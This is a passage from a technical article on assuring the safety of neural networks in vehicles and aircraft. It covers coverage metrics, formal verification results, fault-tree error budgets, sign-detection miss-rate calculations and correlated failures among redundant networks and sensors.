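Full-sized networks behave the same way. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code for each of 15 networks. The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. The ten inputs covered less than 34% of the neurons in every network, and less than 4% in the three self-driving networks. Neuron coverage would help with the faulty edge detector, because a tester trying to activate the second neuron would soon make b bright and notice the failure.

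Researchers have since added variants, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several, including an adaptation of MC/DC. The evidence that high scores indicate good testing is poor:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one measure of robustness, and no significant correlation with another.
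- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with more adversarial images, which somebody has altered to cause errors, tended to score lower on an MC/DC-style measure (a correlation of −0.54).
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted the faults that different test sets revealed and found that significant correlations with coverage were rare.

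High scores are also easy to reach. Starting from 12 images, *DeepXplore* could generate tests in about ten seconds that activated every neuron of a self-driving network outside certain hard-to-activate layers.

Tests designed to increase neuron coverage may still find failures that other methods miss. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) agreed with earlier work that such tests are less effective than gradient-based testing, which changes an image in whichever direction most increases the network's error. But they also found that retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered. Neuron coverage is therefore a reasonable way to generate varied tests, but a high score should not reassure an assessor.

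### Proving a property for every input in a set

Formal verification proves by calculation that a property holds for every input in a defined set. The edge detector with its correct weights can illustrate the simplest technique, interval propagation. Suppose a is between 0.8 and 0.9, and b is between 0.1 and 0.2. Then a − b is between 0.6 and 0.8, and b − a is always negative, so the second neuron gives 0. The output must therefore be between 0.6 and 0.8, which proves that the network reports an edge for all the infinitely many inputs in the set.

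Interval bounds can also be too loose. Suppose pixels a and b both lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and the property to prove is that the network reports no edge. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.4, so adding the intervals gives an upper limit of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5. But the two neurons can never be positive together, and a solver can show this by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second neuron gives 0 and the network's output is at most 0.4. If b is larger, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is again at most 0.4. Both cases stay below 0.5, which proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, needs a lot of computation when there are many neurons to split.

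*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample or leave it undecided. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182, though its results varied widely between groups of problems.

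| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

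The solver proved every property of the largest network, so size alone does not decide the outcome. Some of those properties, however, allow changes to only a single pixel.

The traffic sign results are the most relevant to cars. Two of the three networks classify over 95% of German test signs correctly, but the solver proved none of the 45 robustness properties and found counterexamples to 36. The sample is small (three images per network, each with five sizes of disturbance), but it shows that a network can have a low error rate on ordinary images and still misclassify images very similar to them.

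The competition also includes an object detector, for which the winner proved 66 of 72 properties. To make the proofs feasible, the problem designers replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network and used images of 52 by 52 pixels, a far lower resolution than a car's camera provides.

No known method is fast on every network. One set of competition problems illustrates why by encoding formulas of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as small networks. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which would settle a famous open question by proving that P equals NP. The argument concerns the worst case and implies little about the networks engineers want to use. Four of the competing tools solved all 100 of these problems.

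A proof can also be wrong if the tool that produced it is faulty. Even the winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. On the vision transformers, one tool reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the designers had already removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, so an unreliable tool could get a perfect score there. The organisers' long-term aim is to require proofs that others can check.

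Rounding also complicates verification, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the car's chip rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues note that changing the order of operations can change the answer for a borderline input. A manufacturer relying on a proof should therefore ask for a margin larger than the rounding error.

### What a proof adds and what it leaves open

A proof rules out every failure within the set of inputs it covers, whereas a million successful tests can still miss a failing input. The proof also does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it needs no operational profile and remains valid against an attacker who can choose any input in the set.

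The proof covers only a specified set of inputs. For images, this set usually consists of one photograph and every version of it that differs by a small amount in each pixel. People can write down the correct behaviour for this set because a photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after such small changes. The proof does not extend to images of other pedestrians, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain one.

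Other ways of defining the set have similar problems. One group of competition problems covers small movements of an indoor robot's camera, with rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. Another uses a second neural network to generate images of a vehicle at a given distance, so that a solver can check every image this network can generate within a chosen range. The solver cannot show that these images represent what real cameras see, so somebody has to show that separately.

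Engineers can prove more when they can state the correct behaviour in terms of the inputs. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a property can cover a whole range of encounters. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties for these networks require the estimate to move in only one direction as sensor readings shift, and the winner settled all 62 problems in that group.

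Developers can also train image networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks that classify small photographs into ten classes. When the permitted change was 2 brightness steps out of 255, one network classified 84% of test images correctly and was provably robust on 66%. For a change of 8 steps, the figures for the same design were 57% and 35%. These percentages come from a sample of images, so whether a proof would succeed for the next image on the road is still a matter of probability.

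### When a test fails

Part 6 treats every failure on a test set as serious and requires developers to assess each one carefully. Salay and Czarnecki observe that this rule is demanding for learned components, which typically fail some tests. A hardware component, by contrast, could have a very low but non-zero error rate.

Their own proposal keeps the standard's emphasis on disciplined development, but it also sets a maximum error rate for the learned component, based on its safety requirements and ASIL. If developers cannot get below that rate, they must design the surrounding system to compensate. Even this adaptation of the software rules therefore depends on a maximum error rate, and the proposal does not explain how to calculate it.

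Engineers in the Swedish car industry had already faced the same question. Borg and colleagues held six workshops with companies including Volvo Cars and the truck maker Volvo AB, using a camera that detects animals as the running example. The participants asked what complete test coverage could mean for a neural network but did not settle on an answer. They also left open whether a network's misclassifications could count as "hardware failures" and, if so, whether the numerical targets in ISO 26262 would apply.

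In the summer of 2017, while ISO 21448 was still in preparation, Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. They recruited respondents through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, so the sample may not be representative, and none of the respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning. Respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising approach and probabilistic methods, which included confidence intervals and Bayesian analysis, the least promising.

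## Deriving a network's allowed error rate from a system safety target

Engineers could use a fault tree to calculate the maximum error rate that Salay and Czarnecki call for, as they do to calculate limits for electronic parts. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and branches down to the component failures that could cause it.

Lines in the diagram meet at gates. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below causes the event above, so engineers add the probabilities, which is a close approximation when they are small. At an AND gate, the event occurs only if all the failures below happen together, so engineers multiply the probabilities if the failures are independent. For example, suppose a car loses its emergency braking if the control computer fails or if both of the computer's power supplies fail. If we use invented failure probabilities of 0.0001 for the computer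 and 0.01 for each power supply, the probability of losing emergency braking is about 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002.

Engineers can also start from a limit on the whole function and divide it among the components. If the braking function's failure probability must be at most 0.0002, they might allow 0.0001 for the computer and 0.0001 for the pair of power supplies. These shares are called failure budgets, and engineers can move probability between them. If the best available computer has a failure probability of 0.00015, only 0.00005 remains for the pair, so each power supply's failure probability can be at most about 0.007 instead of 0.01.

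Aviation practice divides a system's allowed failure rate among its hardware only, so a network's wrong answers have no allowed rate unless someone adds an event for them to the fault tree.

### Sharing the budget with the hardware

Braband and Schäbe show how a classifier could share the budget for random failures with the hardware. A system at SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508, may fail on demand with a probability of at most 0.1. They allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to their left-or-right classifier.

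The classifier's 0.05 has to cover both its errors and the designers' uncertainty about them. The designers know the mean and spread of the "left" objects only from a sample, so Braband and Schäbe calculate the error rate from pessimistic estimates of both. They allow 0.025 for that error rate and 0.0125 for each estimate, in case the true value is even worse, which gives 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05.

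An error rate of 0.025 puts the classifier's threshold about 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. The limit for SIL 4 is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and dividing it in the same proportions leaves 0.000025 for errors, which puts the threshold about 4.06 standard deviations above the mean. That threshold depends on the shape of the bell curve in a region that only 1 object in 40,000 reaches. A sample of a few thousand objects would probably contain none of them, so the designers would not notice if the real distribution had a slightly fatter tail.

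Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the designers know the true type of distribution. They end by challenging other researchers to consider some points on a plane that belong to two classes and come from an unknown process. The challenge is to say what assumptions would allow a safety argument for a classifier, and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice. If nobody can do this, they conclude, at least some kinds of AI are unsuitable for safety-related uses. Designers could still avoid the problem by adding a simple conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and blocks the bad ones.

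### From missed signs to missed images

Pai works through the calculation for an aircraft emergency braking system, from a limit for the aircraft down to an error rate for a single image. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs along the taxiway and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. It can also brake automatically, but the analysis covers only the warning. Pilots also watch for the signs, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

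The fault tree for a faulty warning includes hardware failures and, contrary to normal practice, an event for the learned component. Pai calls this event insufficient performance to distinguish it from a breakdown. The component's share of the allowed error rate is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight involves two signs, which halves the share to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

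The network processes several images of each sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and then needs about 20 metres to stop. The system must be able to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design collects 12 images in that time, so it needs about ten images a second.

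After the network has processed all 12 images, a rule confirms the sign if the network detected it in at least 6 of them, in any order. The component therefore overlooks a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more images.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent (which, as Pai concedes, they are not in a video), the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin:

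probability of overlooking the sign = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For a miss rate of p = 0.1, the terms are:

| Images missed | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 220 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

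So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would overlook about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the allowed rate. The rate of overlooked signs reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p, the probability of missing the sign in a single image, is about 0.124.

Pai turns both figures into requirements. The network's true error rate on new images must be at most 0.124, and the miss rate developers measure on test images must be at most 0.1. The gap leaves some room for the network to do worse in service than in testing.

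Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of missed images in each set of 12 to 0.187, the average share plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 would have three or more misses in about 11% of encounters, even though the component would confirm nearly all of those signs. The figure could serve as a warning level, but not as a limit for every encounter.

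### How much the result depends on the choices

The allowed miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the component needs to confirm a sign. With the same budget, requiring seven detections instead of six would lower the allowed miss rate to about 0.08 per image, and requiring five would raise it to about 0.17.

The size of the budget matters less. Pai states the limit for the whole warning function per flight hour but the component's share per flight. If the share were also per flight hour, a four-hour flight would have a budget of 1.6 × 10⁻³ for two signs, or 8 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, four times the figure in the example. But the allowed miss rate would rise only from 0.124 to about 0.154, because it takes at least seven misses to overlook a sign, so a small change in the miss rate greatly changes the probability of overlooking one.

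Pai adapted the braking system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, the system confirmed a sign after five detections, and the analysis allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. The analysis used a Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently at a constant average rate and sets no upper limit on their number. Under the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of overlooking a sign, twice the objective.

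The choice of distribution alone cannot explain the looser limit. A Poisson distribution with the same average number of misses exaggerates the chance of very many misses, so the usual Poisson approximation would have given a stricter limit of about 0.13. Pai considers the justification for the earlier figures weak but notes that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. Most of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the threshold, because the binomial formula gives a limit of 0.17 with five detections.

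Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which modeled a missing warning as the loss of the warning function. A warning can be missing even when every part of the system is working.

### False alarms

All these limits concern missed signs. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign and assigns the component's whole budget to misses. According to the paper, leaving out false alarms makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

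The omission matters because an aircraft has no such sign in view for most of its time on the ground. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network wrongly sees a sign in 5% of images that contain none, that these errors are independent, and that an aircraft taxis for ten minutes. At ten images a second, that gives 500 sets of 12 images. If the component needs six detections in a set to give a warning, it gives a false one in about 1 taxi operation in 180, compared with about 1 in 11 if it needs only five.

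Lowering the threshold from six to five thus looks attractive if engineers consider only missed signs. A full allocation would need separate budgets for misses and false alarms, and the same threshold would have to satisfy both. The appropriate split depends on the consequences, because an unnecessary warning may only distract the crew, while an unnecessary emergency stop could injure passengers.

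### Errors per image and errors per hour

The aircraft example starts from a limit per sign, which suits a component that responds to signs, but road-vehicle standards usually set limits per hour. For hardware in ASIL D functions, the limit is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a pedestrian detector held to that limit could be wrong on only about one image in ten trillion (10⁻¹³) if every wrong answer were dangerous.

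That figure is useless as a requirement because most errors on single images do no harm. At 50 km/h, a car that detects a pedestrian two images late has travelled an extra 0.9 metres, which usually makes no difference. Whether an error is dangerous depends on how far away the pedestrian is, how long the detector keeps missing them, and whether the car needs to brake.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes converting the hourly failure limit into a per-demand limit with a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people from machinery. If L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour, the component must work with a probability greater than 1 − L/D on each demand. For SIL 3, the specification's performance class allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures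 per demand, which matches a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour at four demands per hour.

Everything then depends on what counts as a demand. The hourly figures below are invented, except for the number of images.

| What counts as a demand | Demands per hour | Failures allowed per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Every camera image | 108,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Every encounter with a pedestrian | 10 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Every encounter in which the car must brake | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |

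All three rows express the same limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the requirement in the last row is about ten million times looser than in the first. Moving down the table does not make the car safer, because it replaces a demand on the network with an assumption about traffic, namely that the car needs to brake for a pedestrian only once in 100 hours. If the car has to brake for one every ten hours, the detector's allowed error rate is ten times too high.

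The engineers also have to define a correct detection. Evaluators usually count a detection as correct if the box drawn by the detector overlaps the human-drawn box by more than some chosen amount. Requiring more overlap raises the measured miss rate without any change to the network. A box that is slightly too small may be harmless, but a box of the right size may be dangerous if it places a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road. Engineers therefore cannot simply put a miss rate from a standard benchmark into a fault tree.

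### A framework for an automated car

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. The framework starts from injuries and derives limits for particular traffic situations. The numbers in the paper's examples are simplified to explain the method and are not BMW's own safety figures.

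The top-level target is based on the rate at which human drivers cause severe injuries and deaths. In the example, people cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The automated system must do better than this by some margin. Werling and colleagues then divide the total allowed rate among hazardous situations, just as a hardware engineer divides an allowed failure rate among parts.

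In one situation, the car in front steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car must notice the obstacle in time. The calculation is:

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a wrong response × chance of a collision × chance of a death

Fleet data suggest one encounter every 50 hours, or 0.02 per hour. Without a response, a collision is certain, and 1 in 10 such collisions is fatal. If this situation may cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the chance of a wrong response must be at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million encounters.

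In other situations, the network's error rate needs no limit. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree would fall between the automated car and the vehicle ahead only about six times in a billion hours. Even if the network failed every time and the car never reacted, the resulting severe injuries would use up only a tiny part of the allowed total.

False braking needs a different calculation because it can happen at any moment, even without an encounter. For such continuous hazards, engineers limit the number of wrong actions per hour and multiply that rate by the share of driving time when the action would be dangerous.

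The same requirement to avoid the partly blocked lane is also assigned ASIL B, based on its ratings of S3, E2 and C3. Developers therefore use ISO 26262's ASIL B methods against coding errors, while the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ applies to the perception system's performance. Treating the two separately is sensible because a program with a low miss rate can still crash, and careful coding would not lower the network's miss rate.

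**Late detections**

Werling and colleagues describe shortfalls in perception with "Safety Performance Variables", random quantities that measure how far a component departs from its specification. They compare the analysis with the fault tree that ISO 26262 uses for hardware. A fault tree treats each part as working or failed, but perception often fails by degrees. If a sensor detects a stopped vehicle late, the car may still brake enough to turn a fatal crash into a minor one. The framework therefore records the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle and simulates the resulting crashes.

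The example car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, each with its own network, and brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters on a test track, the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues add one to each number of misses and two to the number of trials, so that a sensor with no recorded misses doesn't get an estimate of zero. The estimated failure probabilities are then 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the obstacle is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is still about 20 times the limit.

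Simulating 100,000 encounters, including late detections, gives 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ severe or fatal injuries per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, this one situation would cause 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, about seven times the rate for human drivers across all situations.

When a network cannot meet its error budget, engineers may change something else in the car rather than demand a better network. In the example, they find that the car's speed contributes most to the risk, because driving faster means later detection and longer braking distances. Reacting after fewer sensor readings would save time but cause more false braking, and lowering the system's top speed would make it much less useful. They therefore limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, since vehicles usually end up between lanes when the next lane is congested.

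### From a metric to a safety claim

A manufacturer also has to explain why a figure such as "90% of signs detected per image" supports the claim that the system is safe. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a 2017 proposal by Burton and colleagues to write this connection as a contract, in which the learned component guarantees certain behaviour as long as stated assumptions about its surroundings hold.

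For the aircraft system, the guarantee would be that the component overlooks at most one sign in 5,000. The assumptions would include those Pai lists, such as a working, correctly calibrated camera and error-free image transmission. Other parts of the aircraft must then ensure that these assumptions hold, for example by detecting a loose camera.

Burton and Herd distinguish between confidence in the evidence, in its context and in the reasoning that connects it to the claim. In the aircraft example, an assessor would ask whether the developers measured the miss rate of 0.1 correctly, whether their test images resemble the airports where the aircraft will operate, and whether a miss rate of 0.1 per image leads to fewer than one overlooked sign in 5,000. A larger test set improves the measurement but cannot correct a wrong assumption in the binomial formula.

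Pai complains that such work on safety arguments makes connecting metrics to system requirements a key goal without showing how to calculate the connection. The criticism is fair, but the two approaches complement each other, because the fault tree and the binomial formula provide the missing calculation and the contract records the assumptions behind it.

### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

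A limit of 0.124 is derived from rough figures, including an average of two signs per flight, so it is less exact than a measurement on a chip. Burton and Herd cite the economist Sheila Dow's view that a probability is measurable only if people know the range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. Nobody has a complete list of what a car may meet on a public road. Burton and Herd argue that without such knowledge, engineers can no longer make reliable numerical statements and have to rely largely on qualitative judgement.

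Pai responds to doubts about the method by saying that the calculation specifies a requirement and does not verify that a network meets it. The binomial formula gives developers a target for single images. When they test the finished component, they must use real sequences of images, in which misses are not independent, and they may not use the formula to fill gaps in the results.

This reply works for choosing a target. The third digit of 0.124 means very little, but developers don't need it to see that a network with a miss rate of 0.3 is unsuitable. According to the formula, that network would overlook about 4% of signs, nearly 200 times the limit. Without the calculation, developers might have thought that network was good enough, because it sees the sign in 70% of images and the component needs only half of them.

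The reply is weaker if an assessor accepts the miss rate per image as proof that the component is safe. Pai's argument that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction" holds only under the formula's assumptions. But the requirements also keep the original limit of one missed sign in 5,000. A network that meets the per-image limit but misses too many signs in real sequences would still fail that requirement if tested against it.

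## Whether frames, redundant networks and monitors fail independently

Engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of a car's two power supplies only if the failures are independent, meaning that one supply's failure does not change the chance that the other fails. Water that gets into both supplies would break that assumption. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure.

Engineers might multiply failure probabilities in the same way for neural networks. A detector processes several images of each pedestrian, a car can carry several networks, and a monitor can check a network's outputs. In each case, the benefit depends on how often the failures coincide.

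### Successive images of one object

In the aircraft example, a network that misses 10% of images overlooks about 5 signs in 100,000 if its misses are independent. Suppose instead that something such as low sun or a bush hides 1% of signs in every image of them. The network then overlooks at least 1% of signs, which is 200 times as many and 50 times the allowed rate. Its miss rate per image can still be 10% if it misses about 9.1% of the images of the other signs.

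Less extreme patterns have a similar effect. Suppose the miss rate varies smoothly from sign to sign, so that misses in two images of the same sign have a correlation of 0.1. (A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that they always occur together.) If the miss rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities, the network overlooks about 0.8% of signs.

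| How the misses are spread | Images missed | Signs overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.005% |
| Miss rate varies between signs (correlation 0.1) | 10% | 0.8% |
| 1% of signs missed in every image, the rest independently | 10% | 1.0% |

A test that counts only missed images cannot distinguish these three networks, so developers have to count overlooked signs in real image sequences, as Pai requires for the finished component.

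In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (2022), Si, Krini and colleagues apply the multiplication to pedestrian detection. They start with a detector that has an average precision of 90.2% for people and suggest accepting a detection if it appears in at least two of three frames. If each frame has a 0.902 chance of success and the frames are independent, the vote succeeds with a probability of 0.902³ + 3 × 0.902² × 0.098, or 97.3%.

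Si and colleagues state both assumptions openly, but neither is realistic. The detector can process 65.8 small images a second, and at that rate a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only about 40 centimetres between the first frame and the third, so the pedestrian looks almost the same in all three. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), a study of how much test data automated cars need, assumes that images taken less than a metre apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. By that rule of thumb, three frames provide little more evidence than one. The aircraft's images are about 1.5 metres apart, which is better, but distance does not help if the cause of the error lasts for the whole approach.

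The other problem is that average precision is not the probability of detecting a pedestrian. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, but a detector in a car runs at one threshold.

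Two detectors can have the same average precision even if one can find more pedestrians than the other. Suppose one detector never gives a false alarm but cannot find 10% of pedestrians at any threshold, while another can find every pedestrian but 10% of its reports are false at every threshold. Both have an average precision of 90%. A calculation of missed pedestrians should therefore use recall at the chosen threshold, measured at the distances where the car must react.

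### Programs written separately

Long before cars contained neural networks, software engineers tried to make redundant programs fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

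Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. They did not allow the students to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests.

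Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests if failures were independent. Eight programs failed on each of two tests. One pair, with a program from each university, failed 2,297 and 936 times and shared 325 failures, when chance alone would produce about two.

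Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot one way that three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

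Other evidence is more favourable to separate development. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have found them. The only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Daniels and Tudor also cite an estimate by Hatton, based on Knight and Leveson's data, that a vote among three versions would fail 5 to 9 times less often than a single version. That improvement is useful, though far smaller than independence would give.

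The faults caused by ambiguous specifications suggest a similar risk for neural networks, which have no complete specification. If labellers were told to ignore pedestrians behind glass doors, every network trained on their labels would learn to ignore those pedestrians too.

### Networks trained separately

Hardware engineers also allow for shared causes of failure, using a common-cause fraction, usually written β, which is the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other. If each channel fails with a small probability p, both fail with probability of about βp + p². IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating β from features such as how well the channels are separated and how much their designs differ.

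Gottschalk and colleagues derive almost the same formula for two networks, ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between their errors. They measured ρ for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Giving the networks different structures or different kinds of random starting weights barely changed the correlation. Training them on entirely separate images reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

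Five networks each classified about 91% of letters correctly. If their errors had been independent, at least three would have been right on 99.4% of letters, but at least three were right on only 92%.

Gottschalk and colleagues also added a penalty during training to discourage networks from making the same errors. A mild penalty slightly improved the accuracy of a pair's combined answers, but one strong enough to push the correlation below 0.3 reduced the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

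Showing the networks different views was more effective. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. The table applies these correlations to two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and uses an invented β of 0.02 for hardware.

| Two channels | β or ρ | Both fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
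| Hardware with some shared causes | 0.02 | 1 in 48,000 | 48 times |
| Networks with different views | 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 | 4 times |
| Networks with separate training images | 0.58 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |

A second network cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/ρ, however accurate the networks are. These correlations come from small networks that were wrong on roughly 10% to 34% of images, and a modern pedestrian detector may behave differently. But more recent studies give little reason to expect networks to fail independently. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found positive correlations between the errors of every pair of models it compared, including image classifiers.

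Language models provide the most recent figures:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from three developers. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.
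- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more when they were both wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. These numbers do not transfer directly to pedestrian detectors, since language models learn from much of the same text, but the trend is still a reason to worry that better networks will not fail more independently. It also matters for ordinary software, because cheap AI-written programs have led people to experiment with multiple versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

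Some safety proposals nevertheless treat redundant networks as a strong safeguard. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) argues that if one network malfunctions, others can perform the same task. This is true if a chip breaks, but if one network misses a pedestrian because of unusual clothing, the others may miss the same person.

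*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) analyses obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. The design has three modules with two channels each and falls back to a safe state unless all three modules agree. The calculated hazard rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even if every sensor is a camera.

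The calculation relies on the channels failing independently. In an invented example, each of three modules misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, all three modules miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. If 10% of each module's misses have a cause that affects all three, they all miss the same obstacle about once in 1,000 encounters. Requiring the modules to agree protects the train when one fails alone, but not when all three wrongly agree that the track is clear.

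### Separate sensing channels

There is a better physical reason to expect different failures from different types of sensor, because darkness affects a camera but not a radar. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, claims that each sensing subsystem is easier to validate if the car has at least two independent ones. If harm requires two such subsystems to fail together, and the target is one joint failure in a billion encounters, each may fail once in about 32,000 encounters, which is much easier to test.

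Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how much data independent subsystems could save. In their most optimistic case, directly testing whether a perception system is sufficiently safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, and three to 1.5 million. But if two subsystems have a correlation of 0.01, the requirement rises to 37 billion.

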